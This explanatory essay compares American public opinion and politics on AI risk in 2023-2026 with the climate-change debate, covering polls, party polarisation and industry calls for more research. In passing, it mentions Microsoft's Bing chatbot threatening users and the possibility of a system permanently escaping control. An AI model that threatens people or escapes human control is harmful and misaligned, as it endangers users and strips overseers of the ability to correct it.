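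Public feeling about AI had worsened further by the summer of 2026. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of Americans who said AI made them angry rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. Half said they were worried, as did 48 percent of daily AI users.

### One resignation in September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, 27, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Two days later, one post in his thread had 24.1 million views (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026), and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had begun issuing their own warnings.

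Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines. He did not think the companies' safety work was fake, but he thought it could not withstand competition, because researchers who saw the hazards carried on, believing a rival would move faster if they stopped. He also objected to private companies making such a decision alone.

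Evan Hubinger, who was in charge of the relevant work at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct, and gave the estimate of more than 10 percent that soon appeared around the world. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His public agreement made it hard to dismiss Coxon as disgruntled or poorly informed, as companies usually can with a departing critic.

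People had left AI companies over safety before, with much less effect. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares those earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thinks events in 2026 had since made the public more receptive, and he names an incident between OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In Lambert's view, Coxon had no idea how large a reaction he was about to cause, and the story spread because fear is simple and hard to look away from. The explanation is plausible, but Lambert wrote two days after the post and could not test it against other causes, such as Hubinger's reply.

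This time, Dario Amodei called within days for the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing development, and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). The people a slowdown would constrain were asking for one, which had no equivalent in 1988. The political conditions were less helpful. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), President Trump dismissed the warnings, and both parties were debating how to combine safeguards with competition against China.

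### What the September polls measured

Garfinkle (2026) wrote in Fortune, in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, that the message was old and that people were finally scared enough to believe it. Many already believed it in October 2025, eleven months before Coxon resigned, when 53 percent of Americans in a YouGov survey for Yahoo News thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, 2026, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*). But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that barely half as many agreed when the magazine The Argument asked voters a similar question the following summer.

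Polls by Politico and Quinnipiac then appeared before the end of September. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) contains the Quinnipiac results.

| Poll | When | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | May to June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
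| Politico | 13 to 15 September 2026 | How large the risk is that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% moderate or higher, including 17% "almost certain" |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Their concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The polls in the table differ too much to be read as a trend. It is unlikely that half the people who expected catastrophe in October changed their minds by June and then changed them back in September. The samples differed, since The Argument polled registered voters and the others polled adults, but the questions differed more. "Destroy humanity" can mean something short of extinction. Politico's respondents could choose "moderate", which could describe a 5 percent chance to one person and a 40 percent chance to another.

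Quinnipiac's question is the easiest to say yes to, because people can be very concerned about an outcome that is likely or about one that is unlikely but terrible. An earlier YouGov survey asked about both concern and likelihood, and the two rankings of extinction threats differed somewhat. In that survey, 44 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70 percent for nuclear weapons.

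Wording also affects what people seem to want done. When Politico asked whether to pause AI because it is already "good enough" or continue for the benefits, 48 percent chose to pause and 31 percent to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that most Americans wanted slower development without a stop. In May 2025, 77 percent already wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right the first time, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025).

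Repeated poll questions give better evidence of change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that this concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 but barely changed among conservatives. Quinnipiac repeated its question about harm in daily life, and the result was 55 percent in March and 53 percent in September. So the September alarm probably raised concern about extinction among part of the public without making Americans as a whole more pessimistic about AI in their own lives.

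The polls also complicate the theory that extinction warnings are a sales pitch. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders sincerely believed their warnings, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people apparently distrust these executives but think their warnings are sincere.

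### Concern without priority

People can worry about a danger without wanting politicians to put it first. In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. Although 27 percent thought human extinction likely, Jain reports that 25 percent of all voters held that view and did not rank AI that high. That leaves about 2 percent who both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two issues.

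That was before Coxon's resignation, but the September alarm seems to have changed little. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* puts the category closest to AI, the advancement of computers and technology, at 1 percent in both August and September 2026, though the September survey began a week before Coxon resigned. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities shortly before the November midterm elections. An AP-NORC survey also put living costs well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

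Gallup's open question can understate concern about AI, since a person worried about losing a job to AI may answer "jobs". The environment, including climate change, also stood at 1 percent in 2026, decades after governments began passing climate laws, so a low ranking doesn't prevent legislation. But politicians who ignore a low-ranked issue have little to fear from most voters, and action depends more on officials, companies and organised campaigners.

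### Whether extinction risk crowded out present harms

Kayser-Bril's charge that extinction warnings distract from present harms was already common in 2023. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging company Signal, called talk of extinction a "ghost story" that was hijacking the debate about regulation. The charge holds only if attention to one danger reduces attention to others.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this claim in experiments published in 2025. They showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain news headlines that warned of catastrophe from AI, described present harms such as bias, or emphasised benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harms. All the groups were already more worried about present harms.

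This is good evidence that one fear does not displace another in readers' minds, at least soon after they read a headline. It does not show whether one issue displaces another in newsrooms and parliaments, where a front page has one lead story and a committee has a fixed number of hearings.

The results in those institutions were mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 when extinction risk had been in the news for months, also covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. That August, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. This was more than twice its largest earlier grant to the group. At the Bletchley summit, though, three of the four discussions about risks concerned catastrophic dangers, and only one covered issues such as democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British organisers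 said that other international processes were better suited to addressing present harms, but critics could fairly reply that world leaders were not attending those.

Climate research suggests that both sides may be partly right. Matthew Sisco and colleagues found that during the COVID-19 pandemic, attention to climate change fell as attention to the virus rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. If AI works the same way, extinction warnings could draw attention away from present harms without reducing concern about them. The records from 2023 show little sign of a large loss, but nobody has yet done a comparable study of the much bigger alarm in September 2026.

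### What set off the three jumps

In all three cases, a specialist with inside knowledge repeated an existing warning when ordinary people had their own reasons to listen. Hansen spoke during a heatwave, and Hinton spoke to people who had just tried ChatGPT. Coxon's readers had lived with AI at work and at home for several years, and many had already told pollsters that they feared it. Hansen's 1987 testimony and the earlier AI resignations reached few people, though the messages were similar and the speakers credible, so expertise and a good argument were not enough to draw public attention.

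Public attention to climate change jumped in 1988 during a drought that cost American farmers billions of dollars, but attention to AI risk jumped in 2023 and 2026 without a disaster. AI had caused real harms before the spring of 2023, but none resembling the catastrophe Hinton feared, and the incidents of 2026 were small beside what Coxon predicted. This is evidence against the common assumption that the public will take AI risk seriously only after a catastrophe. It is still unclear whether governments will act without one, because AI stayed near the bottom of voters' priorities both times public attention was high.

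## From shared concern to party division: climate after 1988, AI after 2023

When global warming became front-page news in 1988, some of the first politicians to promise action were conservatives. Twenty years later, Americans' beliefs about the climate depended heavily on which party they supported. Concern about AI also crossed party lines at first, but by September 2026 Democrats' and Republicans' views on it were diverging.

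### Conservatives who promised action

On 31 August 1988, George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, told an audience in Michigan that people who felt powerless against the greenhouse effect were forgetting about "the White House effect". He promised to hold an international conference on the environment in his first year in office.

Four weeks later Margaret Thatcher, Britain's Conservative prime minister and a chemist by training, warned the Royal Society that humanity might have begun "a massive experiment with the system of this planet itself". In November 1989 she asked governments at the United Nations to agree on a climate treaty by 1992 and then add binding protocols to it.

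Some Republican senators had taken up the subject before Bush. John Chafee of Rhode Island held hearings on the greenhouse effect in June 1986, and Robert Stafford of Vermont introduced a bill on it in the summer of 1988. As late as 2003, John McCain of Arizona and the Democrat Joe Lieberman sponsored a bill to cap American emissions, which failed 43 to 55 with six Republicans in favour. Few Republicans sided with McCain on this, but the party still nominated him for president in 2008, and he campaigned on a cap.

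### When American voters split

In 1997 Gallup asked Americans whether the effects of global warming had already begun. About half of Democrats and half of Republicans said yes. By 2008 roughly three-quarters of Democrats said yes, but only about two-fifths of Republicans did.

The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap studied this change in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views of Global Warming* (2011). They combined ten of Gallup's yearly telephone surveys, from 2001 to 2010, each with a national sample of about 1,000 adults. They then used regression to separate the effects of party and ideology from those of age, sex, race, income, education and religion. The share of each party who said the effects had begun changed as follows:

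| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 points |

Two-thirds of the widening in the party gap came from Republicans becoming less convinced. McCright and Dunlap also found that better-educated Democrats were more concerned than other Democrats, while among Republicans education made little difference or was associated with less concern. This counts against the idea that sceptics had simply not heard the science.

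Surveys that begin in 2001 are too late to show when the parties began to split over climate, but Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser surveyed Americans before and after the autumn of 1997, when President Bill Clinton was campaigning for what became the Kyoto Protocol. Opinion in the country as a whole hardly changed, but the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans widened within months.

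### Why voters divided

Few people can judge a climate model for themselves, so many rely on politicians they trust. If this caused the split, voters should have moved after their leaders did, and the 1997 surveys fit this well. Robert Brulle and colleagues (2012) combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 and found that public concern followed politicians' statements and votes more closely than it followed extreme weather or new science. There is also some support from Britain, where Conservative leaders kept backing climate policy, all but a handful of members of Parliament voted for the Climate Change Act in 2008, and voters divided less sharply than in the United States.

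McCain's candidacy doesn't fit this explanation well, because Republican voters kept moving away from scientists' views while their nominee supported a cap on emissions. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) suggest a reason. They found that American news about the climate carried more messages from Democrats than from Republican sceptics, and that Republicans' doubts tended to grow after the Democratic messages. On this account, Republican voters were reacting against Democrats such as Al Gore as much as they were following anyone in their own party.

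People may also deny a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay of Duke University tested this in *Solution Aversion* (2014). Participants read a scientific statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 °F this century, paired with a proposal for either government regulation or free-market technology. Among Republicans, 22 percent accepted the forecast when it was paired with regulation and 55 percent when it was paired with free-market technology. Democrats' answers did not depend on the remedy. In another experiment, supporters of gun control played down violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws, so the effect isn't limited to conservatives.

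The samples were small, and a change in what people tell an experimenter may not last, but Thatcher's later views followed the same pattern. By her 2002 book *Statecraft*, she had turned against climate campaigners. She complained that global warming provided "a marvellous excuse for worldwide, supra-national socialism", and she objected largely to the policies others proposed in response.

The last explanation is that organised campaigns aimed their sceptical arguments at one party. Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman (2008) examined 141 English-language books that played down environmental problems and found that 92 percent had ties to conservative think tanks. Industry money helped to spread the arguments. The study shows who supplied them, but not how many voters they persuaded.

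These explanations are hard to tell apart in the American record because they all predict a split around 1997. At that time, a Democratic president took up the issue, Kyoto made the remedy concrete and expensive, and opponents of the treaty had the most reason to campaign. All three probably contributed, but the evidence for the influence of party leaders seems strongest because it includes both experiments and observed changes in opinion over time.

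### AI's start across party lines

In September 2023 the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body for the most advanced AI. Two years later they introduced a bill that would make developers submit such systems to a federal testing programme before release. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes a narrower plan from the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them.

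The most lopsided vote came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a large tax and spending bill. House Republicans had put a ten-year ban in the bill, and the Senate's version tied a similar ban to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, proposed removing it.

Senators agreed less than the number suggests. Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise had collapsed and he was certain to lose. Many of the objections concerned children's safety, musicians' rights over their own voices and the powers of the states, so the vote is weak evidence that 99 senators feared catastrophe. It does show that Republican senators were willing to reject something the AI industry badly wanted.

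The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, dealt directly with catastrophe. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. Organisers of open letters look for unlikely allies, so the list is weak evidence of how many conservatives agreed. But a Republican who wanted to support the statement would be joining well-known conservatives.

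Republican voters were at first more worried about AI than Democratic voters, whereas the two groups had started with similar levels of concern about climate. According to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025), Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) shows that this gap had disappeared by June 2025, when 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. A year later, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans.

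### The gap in September 2026

Concern about extinction followed a similar course. On YouGov's repeated question, conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals in 2023, but by September 2026 liberals were much more concerned than conservatives.

That month the polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points for the whole sample. It found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The party gap differed in size in other polls, including YouGov's survey of 18 to 21 September (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026) and one by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

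| What people said | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov, 2023) | 42% | 45% | −3 points |
| The same (YouGov, September 2026) | 61% | 44% | 17 points |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, September 2026) | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
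| More anxious than hopeful about AI (Navigator, October 2026) | 46% | 34% | 12 points |
| AI needs more regulation (Navigator, October 2026) | 74% | 61% | 13 points |

The gap on extinction moved by 20 points in about three years, while the climate gap that McCright and Dunlap measured grew by 30 points in nine years. The comparison is rough because YouGov's figures are broken down by ideology and the climate figures by party. Some of the gap may not be specific to AI. When YouGov asked people whether they were concerned that any technology would end the human race, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans said they were.

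The direction of movement matters more than the speed. Republicans lost much of their belief in global warming, but conservatives' concern about AI ending humanity fell by only one point, and nearly all the change in that concern came from liberals. The trend on the broader question of AI in daily life is less reassuring. *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026) reports that Republicans have become less concerned over the last few years. They may be growing more comfortable with the AI they use without feeling any safer about future AI.

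Democrats and Republicans still agree on some goals. AP-NORC found that similar shares of each wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, as did about 8 in 10 adults overall. The two groups also agreed on protecting workers, but differed more on environmental harm and on competition with other countries. Neither party had a clear lead in public trust on AI, with 23 percent of adults trusting the Democrats more, 21 percent the Republicans and 39 percent neither.

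### Whether Republicans are following Trump

On 14 September 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, President Trump posted that the idea of AI destroying the world was a hoax. He called it "even wilder" than the investigation of his links to Russia or "the Global Warming Scam", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) reports that he also accused Democrats of stoking the panic. No Republican president gave voters such a blunt signal about global warming in the years after 1988.

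In AP-NORC's interviews, which began ten days later, most Republicans still said AI was developing too fast. Some Republican politicians did not follow Trump either. Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk", and Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a slowdown. His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, wanted to halt frontier research.

Trump's posts also came too late to have started the split, because Pew's survey in June had already found Democrats more concerned. His presidency as a whole fits the timing better. He had backed faster AI development since returning to office in January 2025. Republicans had been the more worried party, but over the next year and a half that difference disappeared and then reversed. The Washington Times (2026) cites a poll in which the parties' views of AI companies were about the same in 2024 but far apart two years later.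 In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, which suggests that people judge AI partly by who is in charge of it.

Democratic politicians have started to take up the warnings about AI, which could widen the gap if Merkley and Stecula are right about climate. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, describe the party turning anxiety about AI into a theme for the next presidential campaign. Within days of Trump's posts, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order speeding up a California law on independent oversight and shutdown switches, and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania called for federal rules. These may be good policies, but Republican voters could come to see the warning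 as a Democratic slogan.

### Dislike of the remedy, and campaigns

Sixty-one percent of Republicans told Navigator they wanted more regulation, so a simple aversion to regulation does not explain the AI gap. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86 percent of Americans, who must have included many Republicans, supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

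The fear that AI regulation would lose the United States its lead over China divides the parties. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a Politico poll in which Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead of other countries. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that only China is happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI. Someone who believes that safety measures would let China win has a motive to doubt the danger, which is the reasoning Campbell and Kay described.

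Still, conservatives' concern about extinction has not fallen, so dislike of the remedy may so far have affected their policy preferences more than their beliefs about the risk. Researchers could test this by adapting Campbell and Kay's experiment to AI. They would give all participants the same forecast of catastrophe, pair it with either a slowdown in American AI development or a testing agreement that also binds China, and see whether Republicans found the forecast more believable when it came with the agreement.

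The campaign explanation fits AI less well than climate. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the AI industry's largest political network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Groups that favour safeguards or oppose the industry outspent the industry's supporters in the 2026 midterm elections, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. Money on this scale can affect how politicians vote, but neither side has aimed its message at only one party.

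Some people on the right do argue against the warnings, though. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, attributes the alarm to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Climate sceptics have also criticised the warnings. In *Why the AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong*, an article on the climate-sceptic site Watts Up With That, Worrall (2026) argues that hacking a weak computer system is not a global doomsday. The article appeared three days before Trump compared AI fears to global warming. The Dossier had already presented the climate and AI warnings as coming from the same people.

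Worrall's point about hacking is fair, and readers can judge it without knowing his views on the climate. The larger danger for AI warnings is that readers who already distrust climate scientists may stop judging such points separately, and dismiss AI warnings as more "alarmism" without needing a new argument. It is too early to say how many people do this, but the share of conservatives who fear extinction has held steady at 44 percent, which suggests that many do not.

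The division is clearer in Congress than among voters, but it doesn't neatly follow party lines. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years, while other Democrats preferred a select committee or safety reviews. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, rejected an emergency moratorium but wanted a summit on safety. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found that lawmakers agreed on little.

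### What a repeat of the climate split would look like

The strongest sign that AI risk was dividing the parties as climate did would be a fall in conservatives' concern on YouGov's repeated question, from 44 percent to 30 or lower, while liberals stayed near 61. Republicans would also stop giving human control the same priority as Democrats. One more poll with a wide gap would not be enough, because liberals could be reacting to Trump or to a frightening month of news. If AI followed the climate pattern in detail, the gap would be widest among well-educated people, with concern rising with education on the left and falling with it on the right.

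A change of president would further test whether AI is following the same path as climate, where the party gap persisted under both Republican and Democratic presidents. If a Democrat wins in 2028 and Republicans again become the more worried party, as they were in 2021 and 2023, the gap of 2026 will look more like distrust of whoever was in power. If Republicans become less worried even then, AI will be following the climate pattern.

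## Calls for more research as a way to delay: climate 1989 to 2003, AI 2023 to 2026

A politician or company that wants to avoid limits can often do so by asking for more research, without denying the danger. Sometimes the request is justified, since protecting against a danger that does not exist is wasteful. Sincere people and those who are stalling use much the same words, so telling them apart requires looking at what they knew and what they did with the findings.

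### From cigarettes to carbon

Cigarette companies developed the tactic of calling for more research to delay action. In mid-December 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American firms met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, after two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, they feared for the survival of their industry. Kayser-Bril writes that they decided to call for more evidence rather than attack the findings directly. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that John Hill, whose public relations firm they hired, convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it.

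Tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC) and announced it on 4 January 1954 with a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. In the advertisement, *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), they told readers that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. They promised to help pay for research but set no deadline for it and named no result that would change what they sold. PBS noted that after forty years and tens of millions of dollars, the committee's successor still could not find proof that smoking caused any illness. The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson summed up the strategy as "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 document quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*.

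Industries that produced or burned fossil fuels formed the Global Climate Coalition in June 1989, a year after James Hansen's testimony. It began inside the National Association of Manufacturers with 16 organisations and had 79 two years later, according to Brulle's *Advocating inaction* (2022). Electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries supplied about 45 percent of its members on average, and oil and gas about 15 percent. In July 1989 the coalition told Congress that the evidence of harm was inconclusive, possibly exaggerated, and did not yet merit action. It also wanted industry scientists to take part in any research.

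Two weeks earlier, the coalition had released a study forecasting that a 20 percent cut in emissions would raise power costs by 20 percent for industry and 15 percent for households. It therefore relied on forecasts of the cost of climate policy even though it rejected climate forecasts. In its mission statement, reproduced in DeSmog's *Global Climate Coalition (GCC)*, the coalition said that existing evidence did not support "actions aimed solely at reducing or stabilizing greenhouse gas emissions".

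The coalition's own experts were less doubtful. In December 1995 Lenny Bernstein of Mobil drafted a primer on climate science for the members. He wrote that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect, and for the potential impact of human emissions, was "well established and cannot be denied" (Climate Files, *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer*). He also described real uncertainties and spent several pages explaining why leading sceptics' theories were unconvincing. Before the primer became public, members removed the rebuttal of the sceptics and the parts about what scientists agreed on. A coalition bulletin from December 1995 cited two of the sceptics Bernstein had rebutted.

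By 1998 governments had adopted the Kyoto Protocol, and its American opponents worried that they had argued too much about cost. That April, Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, circulated a draft plan to shift the argument to science. People from Exxon, Chevron and several conservative groups had helped write it. They thought that objecting on cost alone made the United States look selfish. They had also seen a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans" in which 58 percent became more likely to oppose Kyoto when told that some scientists found the evidence insufficient.

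Walker (1998), in *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan*, set out conditions for "victory", the first being that average citizens "understand" the uncertainties in climate science. The plan was to recruit five scientists who had not been prominent in the debate and train them to speak to the media. It budgeted $5 million for a data centre that could fund research, including a complete critique of the IPCC's work. Yet progress would be measured by counts of sceptical news articles, radio appearances and the like. By these measures, the plan would have succeeded if more people came to believe in the uncertainty, even if the research reduced it.

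The draft soon leaked, and a member of Congress had denounced it by 27 April (Congressional Record, 1998). It is unclear how much of it the companies carried out.

Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster, gave politicians similar advice in a 2002 strategy memo. He described the scientific debate as "closing [against us] but not yet closed" and told them to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate", because voters would change their views if they thought scientists had settled the matter. He also suggested calling for more research into burning fuel efficiently, so that Republicans would have something to support. *Before Rubio, Before Luntz* (Halperin, 2013) quotes the memo.

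Frank Luntz said in a 2006 Frontline interview that he had written the passage mainly in 1997 and 1998, when the science was uncertain, and would no longer include it. This defence has some merit for the early drafts, since the IPCC had been cautious in 1995, but it doesn't explain why he was still giving the advice in 2002. Someone who calls for more research while expecting it to go against him, and wants to use the time before it does, isn't trying to learn the answer.

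### Research in place of limits

Governments could also call for more research and pay for it themselves. In 1990 Congress passed the Global Change Research Act, which created a lasting federal programme. President George H. W. Bush signed it while his negotiators were resisting binding targets for the 1992 climate treaty.

President George W. Bush called for more research after the National Academy of Sciences had already given him an answer. In March 2001 he rejected the Kyoto Protocol, citing harm to the economy and the incomplete state of scientific knowledge. In May his staff asked the Academy which parts of the science were certain. The Academy replied within a month that human activities were adding greenhouse gases to the air and raising temperatures, although it could not rule out that natural variation accounted for a significant part of the change. Five days later Bush announced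 a new research initiative. The Climate Change Science Program (2002) said the initiative's purpose was "to reduce significant uncertainties in climate science".

Bush created the Climate Change Science Program in February 2002 to direct both the initiative and the older federal research. Mahoney (2003), who ran it, told a Senate committee that it would act as a "credible fact finder".

Much of the research was valuable, and American satellites and climate models supplied evidence that later strengthened the case for limits on emissions. But a government could fund research and limit emissions at the same time. Britain opened a national centre for climate research in 1990 and accepted a binding limit at Kyoto.

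### When waiting is worth it

The good-faith argument for waiting is that research costs little, while a mistaken policy may be expensive. Thomas Schelling's group relied on this argument in 1980, as did the Academy in its 1983 report. Schelling's group expected to learn faster than the problem developed. A short calculation shows when this reasoning holds.

Suppose that protection against a danger costs *c*. The danger is real with probability *p*, and if it is real it will cause harm *H*. Acting now would avoid a share *a* of the harm, and acting after a study would avoid a smaller share *b*. For now, assume that the study is free, that it settles the question, and that the government then acts only if the danger is real. The expected costs are:

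- **Act now:** c + p(1 − a)H
- **Study first:** p[c + (1 − b)H]

Studying first is cheaper only if

p(a − b)H < (1 − p)c

The left side is the extra harm to expect from acting late. The right side is the money the government can expect to save by not protecting people from something harmless. If the chance of danger is 10 percent, the harm is 100 and protection costs 1, the condition becomes 10(a − b) < 0.9. Waiting then pays only if it loses less than 9 percentage points of the avoidable harm. Changing one number at a time moves that limit a long way:

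| Change to the example | Waiting pays only if it loses less than |
|---|---|
| None (p = 0.1, H = 100, c = 1) | 9 points |
| Chance of danger is 1 percent | 99 points |
| Chance of danger is 50 percent | 1 point |
| Protection costs 5 | 45 points |
| Harm is 1,000 | 0.9 points |

People who agree on the costs can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to wait if they disagree about how likely the danger is. The decision should also change with the evidence, so someone who waits because the chance of danger is 1 percent should be ready to stop waiting when it reaches 50 percent.

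Real studies often fail to settle anything. If a study has a chance *s* of giving an answer, and the government acts late anyway when it gets none, the expected saving falls to s(1 − p)c. If *s* is one in four, the limit of 9 points drops to 2.25. If no study could settle the question, waiting would add harm and save nothing. Never acting could be even worse. In the original example, early action that avoided just half the harm would prevent an expected loss of 5 at a cost of 1.

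Early action can also be hard to reverse. A government that bans a technology may destroy companies and give up benefits that it cannot easily recover if the technology turns out to be safe. If this adds a loss of 4 whenever the danger is not real, the saving from waiting becomes 0.9 × 5, and the limit rises from 9 points to 45. Steps that are easy to undo lower the limit. If the government could cancel its protection after spending only a fifth of the cost, the limit would fall to 1.8 points.

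The test gives little support for waiting when applied to the climate in 2001. The Academy had just confirmed that people were warming the planet, so the chance of some danger was high. Legislators can repeal a carbon tax in a year, but much of the carbon dioxide emitted while they wait stays in the air for centuries. The size of the harm was still uncertain, which was a better reason to start with modest limits than to set none.

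AI is harder to judge because people dispute nearly every number. The most important one is the share of harm that late action could still avoid. That share would be high if people could correct a dangerous system after its first serious failure, and studying first would then often be sensible. It would be almost zero if such a system permanently escaped control.

### Whether AI rules should wait for evidence

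California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 partly because he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He also objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could prove equally dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether a system was used in a risky setting. But he agreed with the bill's sponsor that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

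Others relied more on the lack of evidence. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Newsom that they saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that governments should write new rules only once they understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

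In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors made the academic case for a high standard of evidence for policies that commit a government heavily. Such a standard is reasonable because restricting a chatbot protects nobody if a library already supplies the same instructions, and a law built on the wrong theory of the danger can lock in the wrong defences. They proposed four milestones: a classification of the ways AI could cause harm, research on the marginal risk of each, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint of responses for different conditions. They also supported testing, monitoring and incident reporting, so they were not asking governments to do nothing.

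Casper and colleagues find the milestones too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have reached them. Their larger objection is that a high standard of evidence favours whatever is easy to measure and has happened before. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights reassured engineers before it exploded on the tenth. Companies also control much of the evidence about AI. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, the company fixed it but never published a report on what went wrong.

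Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how developers work. A process rule might require developers to register a model or report an accident. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union fully met nine, while the United States and Britain each met only one, having set up a government AI institute.

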